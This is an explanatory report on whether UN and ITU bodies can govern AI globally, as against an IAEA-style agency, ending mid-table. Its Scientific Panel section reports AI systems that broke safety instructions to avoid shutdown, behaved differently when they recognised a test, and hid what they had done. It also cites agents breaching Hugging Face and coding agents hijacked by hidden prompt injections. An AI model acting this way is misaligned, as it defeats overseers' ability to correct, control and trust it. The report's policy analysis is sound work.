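# UN and ITU AI initiatives as a basis for global AI governance, compared with an international AI agency

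## What global AI governance would have to do, and what UN bodies may do in law

Global AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and arrangements through which states manage artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it is new. In August 2025 the United Nations (UN) General Assembly created a Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a much older organisation with ties to the UN, writes technical standards for AI. Others have proposed an international AI agency, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Such an agency would have powers over AI development itself, for instance to inspect, certify or license it.

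A foreign ministry has a limited number of diplomats and technical experts, and must decide whether to assign them to existing bodies or to negotiations for a new one. That decision depends on what work needs doing and who has the legal authority to do it.

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can pay for them. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have none. Rules on how companies build the strongest models therefore need the consent of very few governments, chiefly those of the United States and China. But a finished model is a file of numbers, and anyone who obtains it can copy it and run it on suitable hardware in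 another country. In its 2024 final report, the United Nations High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the Secretary-General convened in 2023, pointed out that national and regional regulations "end at physical borders". It added that the leading companies often have more direct influence over how others use AI than most countries acting alone.

### Seven functions

Governing such a technology comes down to seven functions. Each has a counterpart in aviation, health or the nuclear field.

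- Assessing evidence means establishing what a technology can do and what harm it causes, in a form that rival governments will accept. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation does this for radiation.
- Agreeing on rules means negotiating what states and companies must do or refrain from doing. Governments finished negotiating a ban on nuclear test explosions in 1996, yet the United Nations still describes the treaty as not in force, so a finished text can remain a long way from a working rule.
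- Setting technical standards means fixing the measurements and procedures that an engineer needs in order to follow a rule. The International Civil Aviation Organization does this for air transport, and a pilot can expect the same runway markings in Nairobi and Oslo.
- Receiving incident reports means having one place that hears quickly when something goes wrong. Governments must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The Constitution of the ITU even gives the WHO's most urgent epidemic messages absolute priority on international networks.
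- Verifying compliance means checking that states and companies do what they have promised. IAEA inspectors compare the nuclear material in a plant with the amount that its government has declared.
- Responding to breaches means deciding what happens to whoever breaks the rules. In 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran after the IAEA had reported the country to it.
- Sharing benefits means helping countries that could not develop the technology alone. The Statute of the IAEA directs the agency to seek the greatest general benefit "in all areas of the world", with attention to the needs of poorer regions, and the agency helps countries to set up radiotherapy for cancer.

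The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), also lists seven functions, including standards, incident reporting and compliance. There is good reason to keep verification separate from response. In the Iranian case, for example, the IAEA checked and reported, but the Security Council imposed the sanctions.

The functions need very different amounts of authority. Scientists can assess evidence if they have data and time. Inspectors need the right to enter other people's buildings, and a body that responds to breaches needs the right to penalize a state over its objections. Much of the disagreement over UN bodies and a new agency concerns the powers to inspect and penalize.

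### What the Charter allows

The Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, divides authority among several organs. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, mostly has authority to recommend. Article 10 allows it to discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and to make recommendations on it. The next four articles apply this power to particular subjects or limit it:

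- Article 11 extends it to peace and security, including disarmament, but requires the Assembly to refer any such question to the Security Council if action is necessary.
- Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks for them.
- Article 13 covers studies and recommendations on international cooperation and the development of international law.
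- Article 14 covers measures for the peaceful adjustment of situations that threaten the general welfare or friendly relations.

A resolution on AI under these articles can carry a good deal of political weight. A state that ignores it breaks no law.

The Assembly has binding powers over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget and divides the cost among members under Article 17, and it can create subsidiary organs under Article 22. But it cannot give those organs powers over states that it lacks itself, so no Assembly vote could send inspectors into a data centre against the host government's wishes. General binding rules come from treaties. Article 62 lets the Economic and Social Council, an organ of 54 member states, prepare draft conventions and call international conferences, but any resulting treaty binds only the states that join it.

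The Security Council has much stronger powers. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out its decisions, and Article 103 places obligations under the Charter above those under any other treaty. To use its enforcement powers under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine, under Article 39, that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then call for provisional measures under Article 40, require states to cut economic relations or communications under Article 41, and use armed force under Article 42 if milder measures would not be enough. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council could in principle decide that a dangerous AI system is one. A state could not block enforcement by arguing that AI is a domestic matter, because Article 2 exempts enforcement under Chapter VII from the general ban on interfering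 in a state's internal affairs.

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision on anything but procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle that dispute peacefully under Chapter VI. The Charter contains no such duty for enforcement under Chapter VII, so the United States and China could each block enforcement against itself. Either could also block a change to this rule, because Article 108 requires all five permanent members to ratify an amendment. The Council might well act against a small state or an armed group that misused AI, but it cannot take enforcement action against the United States or China, whose companies run most of the world's AI computing, unless that country allows it.

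Article 97 makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer, and Article 98 adds any functions the main organs entrust to the office. Article 99 also allows the Secretary-General to bring a matter to the Security Council if he or she thinks it may threaten international peace and security. An AI emergency could reach the Council this way, though the Council would not have to act on it.

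### Offices, specialised agencies and the IAEA

The term "UN body" covers organisations with very different degrees of independence. A UN office is part of the Secretariat, the staff headed by the Secretary-General. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which replaced the Secretary-General's technology envoy in January 2025, is one example. Such an office has no member states of its own. It carries out the tasks that the General Assembly and the Secretary-General give it, and it cannot acquire authority over governments by taking on more work.

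A specialised agency is a separate organisation with its own treaty. According to the UN Global Marketplace's *The UN System Organizations*, such agencies have their own legislative and executive bodies, secretariats and budgets. Agreements under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter link them to the UN. The ITU is one of the oldest and grew out of a telegraph union founded in 1865. Its highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, where member states meet every four years to set policy and consider amendments to the treaty. Member states choose their contributions from a scale of classes, with limits on how fast they may reduce them. Companies can join as Sector Members and help to adopt technical recommendations.

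The ITU has more power than the General Assembly in one respect, because Article 4 of its Constitution makes its telecommunication and radio regulations binding on all member states. But Article 48 leaves members "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, and the purposes in Article 1 all relate to telecommunications. The ITU's authority over AI therefore depends on how broadly its members read those purposes, a question they addressed in Resolution 214 in 2022.

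The UN can recommend that the ITU do more, but it cannot order it to. Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Agreement between the United Nations and the International Telecommunications Union* (1947), the ITU agrees to put formal UN recommendations before its appropriate organ "for such action as may seem proper" and to report on the outcome. The Economic and Social Council adopted the draft with some reluctance, noting that "special circumstances" had prevented an agreement closer to those with other agencies and stating that this one should set no precedent.

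The IAEA is more independent of the UN than the specialised agencies are. Like them, it has its own treaty, the Statute, but its agreement with the UN is not based on Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter, and the UN classes it as a related organisation. The agreement, which entered into force in November 1957 and appears in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), recognises the agency as "an autonomous international organization". Article V of the agreement requires the IAEA to consider UN resolutions that concern it, but not to obey them. Under Article III, it reports to the General Assembly at each regular session, to the Security Council when appropriate, and to both whenever a state fails to comply with its safeguards. These safeguards are a system of declarations and inspections that checks whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons.

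The IAEA's ability to report directly to the Security Council matters more for AI than what the body is called. Specialised agencies report to the Economic and Social Council, which can only make recommendations. An AI agency with inspectors would want its findings to reach the Security Council because it is the one organ that can order a response, even if the veto often prevented one. Article 59 of the Charter tells the UN to initiate negotiations, where appropriate, to create new specialised agencies for economic, social and related purposes. That would suit an agency that sets standards or shares benefits, but the IAEA's arrangement looks like a closer fit for one that polices a security risk.

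A new agency would also have to agree with existing organisations on how to divide responsibilities. The IAEA's negotiators argued over the word "primarily" in an early text that made the agency "primarily responsible" for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The two sides removed the word and recorded separately that the agency would have "the leading position in this field". The ITU and several other UN organisations have AI programmes to defend, so the same argument would probably arise over an AI agency.

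### Three meanings of "basis"

When somebody calls the UN the basis for global AI governance, the claim can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

Global AI governance can mean a forum where governments negotiate rules. The UN has the legal means to provide one, since the General Assembly can debate a text and the Economic and Social Council can call a conference. It is less clear whether the UN's current AI bodies serve this purpose. Camelli and de Mooij want the Global Dialogue to produce a detailed roadmap for AI governance, but they acknowledge that its founders designed it as a "non-negotiating format". The right participants must also agree, because a treaty with 150 parties but without the United States or China would not cover most frontier AI development.

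A second meaning is an institution that starts small and gains new powers. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper from the United Nations University, leans this way. It advises against rushing into enforceable regulations and favours building up a "regime complex", a set of overlapping agreements and institutions, over time. The law limits this kind of growth. ITU members could amend their Constitution to cover AI more fully, but an office or an Assembly panel would need a treaty or a Security Council decision before it could compel anyone. The Council used that power in 1991 to create a commission to inspect Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq had just lost a war and had no veto, so the case is a weak guide to inspecting American or Chinese laboratories.

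Finally, the UN can provide evidence and legitimacy for a body that states build elsewhere. Legitimacy means that governments outside the founding group accept that the body represents more than its founders' interests. Camelli and de Mooij consider legitimacy the UN's main advantage. They concede that smaller clubs such as the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but they count 118 countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI. Their argument is strong for evidence and for sharing benefits, where those are the countries that most need a voice. It is weaker for verification, which depends first on the consent of the few governments that would have to admit inspectors.

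The IAEA was created in roughly this third way. The UIA's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, an entry in a yearbook of international organisations, traces the agency to a General Assembly decision and dates its founding to 29 July 1957, after eighteen states had deposited their ratifications. The agency's agreement with the UN took effect three and a half months later. The Assembly backed the agency's creation, but the agency's powers came from its Statute and the states that agreed to be bound by it.

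## The Secretary-General's AI initiatives and how far they reach

António Guterres, who became Secretary-General in 2017, leaves office on 31 December 2026. He could commission reports on AI, bring governments together to discuss it and propose institutions to them. Only the member states could make rules or pay for a new body, so his record on AI depends on which of his proposals they adopted and how much they cut from them first.

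### From an IAEA for AI to an expert group

In June 2023, Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but added that only member states could create one. The following month, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and mentioned three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, while the climate panel reviews published research and has no inspectors, so his proposal left open whether the new body would carry out inspections.

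The Secretary-General could appoint advisers without the member states' approval. In October 2023 he convened the Advisory Body, a group of 39 people, according to a later article by its co-chairs in the South China Morning Post. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The members included employees of OpenAI and Microsoft and two Chinese academics, and all of them served in a personal capacity. This probably made it easier for American and Chinese members to endorse the same text, but it also meant that their endorsement did not commit any government or company.

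A week later, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Guterres said the UN was "now fully engaged" in the conversation about AI, according to UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). The group published its interim report that December. It put off choosing an institution and concentrated on the functions that any system would need. The group did not rule out binding global rules and enforcement, but it treated an agency with such powers, which Guterres had suggested at the outset, as a possibility for later.

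The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. It had examined a sample of international AI initiatives outside the UN, and its co-chairs reported that only the seven G7 countries had taken part in all of them, so even China had missed some.

### What became of the seven recommendations

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. By December 2026, governments and UN officials had acted on most of them, though often with smaller measures than the experts had wanted.

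| Recommendation | What the experts wanted | What existed in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Independent experts who publish a yearly report and shorter studies | The Scientific Panel, with a preliminary report and a first thematic brief | Created |
| Policy dialogue | Meetings of governments and others twice a year | The Global Dialogue, once a year | Created in weaker form |
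| AI standards exchange | A forum where standards bodies, companies and civil society compare standards and find gaps | A shared database of AI standards, run by the ITU and two other standards bodies | Created in weaker form |
| Capacity development network | Linked centres that offer training, computing power and data | The Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building | Created |
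| Global fund for AI | Money and donated computing for countries that lack both | A proposal from the Secretary-General | Not created |
| Global AI data framework | Common definitions and principles for the data that developers use to train AI | A UN working group on data governance in general | Not created |
| AI office | A small office in the Secretariat, concerned with AI | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Created, with a wider remit |

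It is unclear how much of this the final report caused. Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* traces the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to the report. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write, slightly more cautiously, in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that it "helped catalyze" them. But governments were already negotiating over both bodies when the report came out, and three days later they promised to create them. The interim report had much more time to influence the negotiators.

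Governments could accept a panel, a yearly meeting and a network of training centres without changing their AI laws or spending much. The network already has 27 centres in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The fund, by contrast, needs large contributions. A data framework would have run into national laws on privacy and copyright, where governments disagree and companies have a lot of money at stake.

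None of the seven recommendations would have given anyone the power to inspect a developer or penalize a state. Even if governments had adopted them all as written, no body would have been responsible for verification or for responding to breaches. For serious incidents, the experts suggested only that governments share them voluntarily through the policy dialogue.

### Why the Advisory Body put off an agency

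The experts discussed an international AI agency and did not recommend one in 2024. They wrote that member states might need a stronger institution, with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They gave three examples of developments that could justify the step:

- the prospect that somebody develops AI systems that people cannot control or contain
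- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state
- signs of "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human abilities, which they did not see in the systems of 2024

Their objection was mainly about timing. They preferred small, flexible institutions while the technology and its risks were still changing quickly. They also recognized that AI moves fast and is hard to inspect, so a government that waits for a clear threat may respond too late. They therefore wanted scientists to keep assessing the evidence and governments to keep talking, so that nobody would be taken by surprise. Member states would decide whether to start formal negotiations.

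These conditions are hard to apply because the experts attached no measurements to them and did not say who should decide when one is met. A "prospect" of uncontrollable systems is especially vague, and by late 2026 many people in power thought it real. Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called in September for slower AI development. The governments of Norway and Finland called for control of frontier models, the most capable ones, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call by 20 November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

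A supporter of an agency could reasonably argue that the first condition now holds. An opponent could answer that company leaders' fears are not the same as evidence. The Scientific Panel could help settle this, but no UN procedure turns a scientific finding into a decision to negotiate. Two years after the report, governments have no set point at which they must reconsider the experts' "not yet".

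### What governments promised in the Global Digital Compact

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. Russia tried to add a paragraph against UN intervention in domestic affairs, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. The Assembly then adopted the texts without a vote. In a speech, Guterres called the Compact "the first universal agreement on the governance of AI".

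The chief commitments on AI concern institutions and help for poorer countries. Governments agreed to:

- create the Scientific Panel and start the Global Dialogue, both within the UN
- call on standards bodies to cooperate on AI standards that support safety and human rights
- help developing countries to build AI capacity
- ask the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance that help, taking into account the fund that the Advisory Body had proposed

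In the same document they asked him for a plan for an office to coordinate the UN's digital work.

Guterres's description is accurate but incomplete. Nearly every government accepted the text, more than had accepted any earlier agreement devoted to frontier AI. But the Compact is not binding, and the Panel and Dialogue it promised deal only with non-military AI. A government can meet almost all of these commitments without requiring its companies to test a model, report an accident or admit an inspector. The Compact succeeded in bringing countries together, and its mild commitments made that possible.

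The first Dialogue met in July 2026, almost 22 months after governments promised it. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

The UN is also no longer the only body offering such countries a seat. In remarks in Shanghai that same month, published by UN India, Guterres called the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China has promoted, the "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. He needs China's support for the UN process, and he cannot stop a government from setting up another forum.

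### An office and a fund in a cash crisis

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies grew out of that request in the Compact. The last technology envoy, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, now leads it. Its staff advise the Secretary-General, coordinate digital policy among UN organisations and help to carry out the Compact. The office therefore covers AI along with other subjects, such as internet access and data, whereas the experts had imagined an office for AI alone.

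When the General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, it asked the Secretary-General to support both from existing resources. Those resources were shrinking. Member states owed the UN's regular budget about $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Guterres warned them in a letter that the organisation faced financial collapse. The Assembly set the regular budget for 2026 at about $3.45 billion, well below the previous year's, and cut thousands of posts across the Secretariat.

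Staff are a coordinating office's main expense, so a hiring freeze or a lost post quickly reduces the work it can do. Voluntary donations can fill some gaps, but they also tie the office to its donors' priorities, which is awkward for one that supports an independent scientific panel.

The proposed fund would need far more. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. He pointed out that this was less than one percent of the yearly revenue of a single technology company. The target is nearly as much as the UN's regular budget for the year.

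Hickok and colleagues include a Global Fund for AI among the initiatives that Guterres announced at the July Dialogue, but in November EconoTimes still described it as his proposal. UN officials expected the Barbados summit that month to produce pledges. Xinhua's account, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), mentions a general appeal for investment but no sums. More than two years after the Advisory Body recommended the fund, it has a target but no publicly reported money.

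This also matters for the rest of the system, because a shared testing method is of little use to a government with nobody to run the tests. Gill, citing the World Bank, said before the summit that high-income countries had 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries had six.

### The call from Barbados

Guterres made his most ambitious request on 23 November 2026 in Bridgetown, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN held with the government of Barbados. He asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight".

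In the UN's published text of his remarks, which EconoTimes summarised, Guterres allowed for different national approaches. He wanted countries to use comparable evaluations and common terms, and to learn from each other's serious incidents. He told reporters afterwards that the framework should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that could not manage all this alone.

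Oversight of advanced models comes closer to verification than anything in the Compact, but how close depends on whether evaluators would have a right of access to models or would need the developer's invitation. Gill's description suggests they would need an invitation. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said three days before the summit, describing a framework that countries could use to build their own safety institutions. Such a framework could spread good testing methods, but it could not force an unwilling company or government to accept a test.

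The deadline is also less firm than it appears. Guterres asked states in the speech to develop the framework within a year, but he told reporters that the call was for states to "begin discussions", which is much easier to satisfy.

The summit in Bridgetown issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Governments did not negotiate an agreement there, and the organisers had never planned for one. According to Xinhua, the document urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The call for independent oversight still came mainly from Guterres himself. The organisers left military uses off the agenda.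 Before the meeting, they expected the United States to send a senior diplomat and China to be represented by experts.

Two ideas from the summit would depend less on the UN. Mottley wanted governments to buy a foreign company's models only if they could cut them off in an emergency. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his appeal on AI security before they could enter a market. The appeal had the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Countries could write either condition into national law without an international treaty. But Barbados is a small customer, and a developer might stop selling there. The conditions would put far more pressure on developers if the European Union or a large group of countries acting together imposed them.

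For the wider framework, a short text on testing and common terms looks achievable by November 2027, but oversight with guaranteed access to American and Chinese models does not, unless those two governments decide they want it. Guterres's experience with autonomous weapons is discouraging. In 2023 he called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that select and attack people without human control, but in November 2026 Hickok and colleagues were still describing discussions towards a binding instrument. But a voluntary framework is much easier to write than a weapons treaty, and negotiators could borrow from existing national and industry standards. They could work on it at the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, and during a review of the Compact planned for the Assembly session that opens that September.

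### The search for a successor

Guterres will not be in office to pursue the deadline, and by early December nobody knew who would. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the veto applies as usual. The Council held its tenth informal vote on 30 November, and the leading candidate still faced opposition from two permanent members, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the results for the leading candidates among the eight:

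| Candidate | Position | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | Head of the UN's trade and development body | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh | Diplomat from the United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett | Guyana's ambassador to the UN | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi | Director General of the IAEA | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan had enough support to win if the two permanent members had dropped their opposition. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said all fifteen members wanted a decision before the end of the year but might have to make "contingency plans". Some diplomats thought a senior UN official could serve as caretaker.

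The candidates for Secretary-General have not all approached AI in the same way. In September, one called for regulating AI like nuclear weapons, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Guterres began with a similar position in 2023, and a new Secretary-General who held this view would face the same limits he did. Grynspan's record focuses more on development. In a 2025 report on technology, the organisation she leads called for shared computing facilities and for AI companies to disclose more about their systems.

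The selection procedure encourages candidates for Secretary-General to be cautious. They must avoid a veto from the United States or China, and promising to put American and Chinese AI laboratories under international inspection could provoke one. A Secretary-General can become bolder after taking office, as Guterres did on AI towards the end of his second term, but may then have little time left to follow through.

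The change of leadership threatens some initiatives more than others. The Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies rest on General Assembly decisions, so they will continue under a new Secretary-General or a caretaker, though perhaps with different senior staff. The fund and the Barbados framework depend far more on someone continuing to ask for them. Guterres said he would advise his successor that people must control AI properly if humanity is "to maintain control of our world". The successor can ignore this advice, and no government is accountable if the deadline is missed.

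## The UN Scientific Panel on AI as a source of shared evidence

Governments that disagree about how to regulate AI can still argue from the same facts if they trust the people who collected them. The UN created the Scientific Panel to supply such facts. Its 40 experts began their terms in February 2026, and by December they had published one general report and two shorter briefs. This record is enough to judge how the Panel works and how quickly, but it is too early to tell whether governments will base decisions on its findings.

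### What governments asked for

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the Panel's terms. The Assembly adopted it without a vote. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. UN staff cannot join, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

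The first members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and the other 34 members come from 34 different countries. The United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading models, therefore account for four of the 40 members. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

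Each year the Panel must review existing research and produce one report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can therefore point out that developers test their own models, but it cannot tell governments to require outside testers. The Panel presents the report at the Global Dialogue and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. It can also add thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary.

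Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it sets no rule for when a member with a conflict of interest must stay out of a discussion. The Assembly also encourages states, companies and foundations to add to the UN's existing resources, as long as the contributions are public, so an AI company could help pay for the body that assesses its products.

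All the Panel's activities are limited to non-military AI, although the limit was worded more loosely in a June 2025 UN General Assembly draft. The members therefore left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks. The limit is awkward because the same model can have civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software may also find them in an air-defence system, but the Panel can examine only the civilian use.

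The Panel's future is not secure either. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, although the members are appointed until February 2029.

### The vote on the members

Appointing the Panel's members was more contentious than creating the Panel. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report.

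The American representative cited sovereignty and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Neither complaint fits the Panel well. Article 13 of the UN Charter requires the Assembly to initiate studies on international cooperation, and the Panel may only summarise research, so it cannot regulate AI. The UN's account gives no reason for Paraguay's vote.

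Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee. Its representative said the nominee had close links to Russian state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and warned of a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one without withholding support from the rest.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

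The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and gathered in person in Madrid in April, according to its website. It released its preliminary report on 1 July (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), less than a week before the first Global Dialogue.

The report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) draws on more than 380 sources. The members describe it as "a broad consensus", and none had to endorse every point. The report was written quickly, and this shows in places. According to the executive summary, over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the body of the report the figure applies only to the United States and the starting year is 1940.

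The report covers seven domains:

| Domain | A main finding | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and its likely course | Abilities are growing quickly, and perhaps faster than before | The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for a specific task helps where institutions can make use of it | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and an existing care network treated those who needed it |
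| Economy | Gains depend on skills, data and reorganised work, and nobody knows who will receive them | Young Americans in exposed occupations saw employment fall by roughly 15 percent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | AI gives attackers new tools and new targets | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84 percent of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read |
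| Human rights, information and democracy | AI can persuade people with false claims as well as with true ones | Further training made a model up to 51 percent more persuasive |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI works badly in most of the world's 7,000 languages, and children face amplified risks | Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned smallpox into syphilis |
| Management, governance and reliability | Governments and companies have many instruments but little proof that they work | The Panel found over 40 types of instrument, few of which measure real effects |

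The evidence varies in strength, and some of the best comes from a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary pupils in Türkiye. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better during practice than those without AI, and pupils whose AI tutor gave guided hints did 127 percent better. But in a later test, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. A ministry of education could use that result when deciding which software to buy.

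The Panel's strongest warnings concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The members conclude that current methods of oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of agents. They point to laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and to signs that models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. This laboratory evidence shows that such behaviour is possible but is a poor guide to how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

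The members also list subjects on which they cannot draw confident conclusions. They do not know whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to economy-wide growth, or how much AI helps terrorists and other non-state groups make biological weapons. Economic forecasts range from a productivity gain of under one percent over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply.

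The Panel describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements, but its report does not identify the questions that divided its own members. Diplomats and experts at a February meeting, summarised in the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), had recommended making such disagreements explicit and explaining the assumptions behind them. Disagreements among experts can affect policy because a government may want to wait for more research if all the experts are unsure, but prepare for the worst if half of them are alarmed.

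The Panel's central idea on governance is an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late. The members add that AI developers largely design their own safety tests and set their own risk thresholds, whereas in medicine and aviation outsiders carry out rigorous checks. They favour a mix of binding law and softer tools, such as technical standards and voluntary commitments. The closest they come to institutional advice is calling a UN-based platform for developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and they do not compare it with an international AI agency.

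### Two briefs in the autumn

The thematic briefs let the Panel respond to events without waiting for the next yearly report. The Panel announced the first brief on 21 September in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief examined a breach of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the breach to between May and July, so the Panel published its assessment within about three months of the end of the breach.

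The members found that three conditions for losing control of AI agents had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed the agents to do so. One lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the members were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

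People can cite a real incident and a UN-backed assessment of it to argue that the Advisory Body's first condition for an agency, the prospect of uncontrollable AI, is now met. But the Panel's members did not predict a severe loss of control, and they also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. They suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a bold phrase for a panel confined to non-military AI, since collective security is the Security Council's responsibility.

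The second brief, on how countries can benefit from AI, appeared on 22 November, the day before the summit in Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel found that a country can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build its own. A modest budget can be enough to adapt a language model with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. Investment in data is scarce, although countries can reuse data more widely than anything else they pay for.

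The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* also explains that users can bypass some models' protections more easily in languages with little training data. Countries can check this themselves by developing tests with native speakers. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 83 percent of members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before a system goes into use.

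### How other scientific assessments work

The best-known model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the International AI Safety Report is closer in subject. It began at the 2023 Bletchley summit, where 30 countries agreed to support a shared assessment of frontier AI, according to the UK government.

| | IPCC | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
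|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau that governments elect selects them | The Secretary-General recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them | A chair, whom the British government chose, leads a team of academics |
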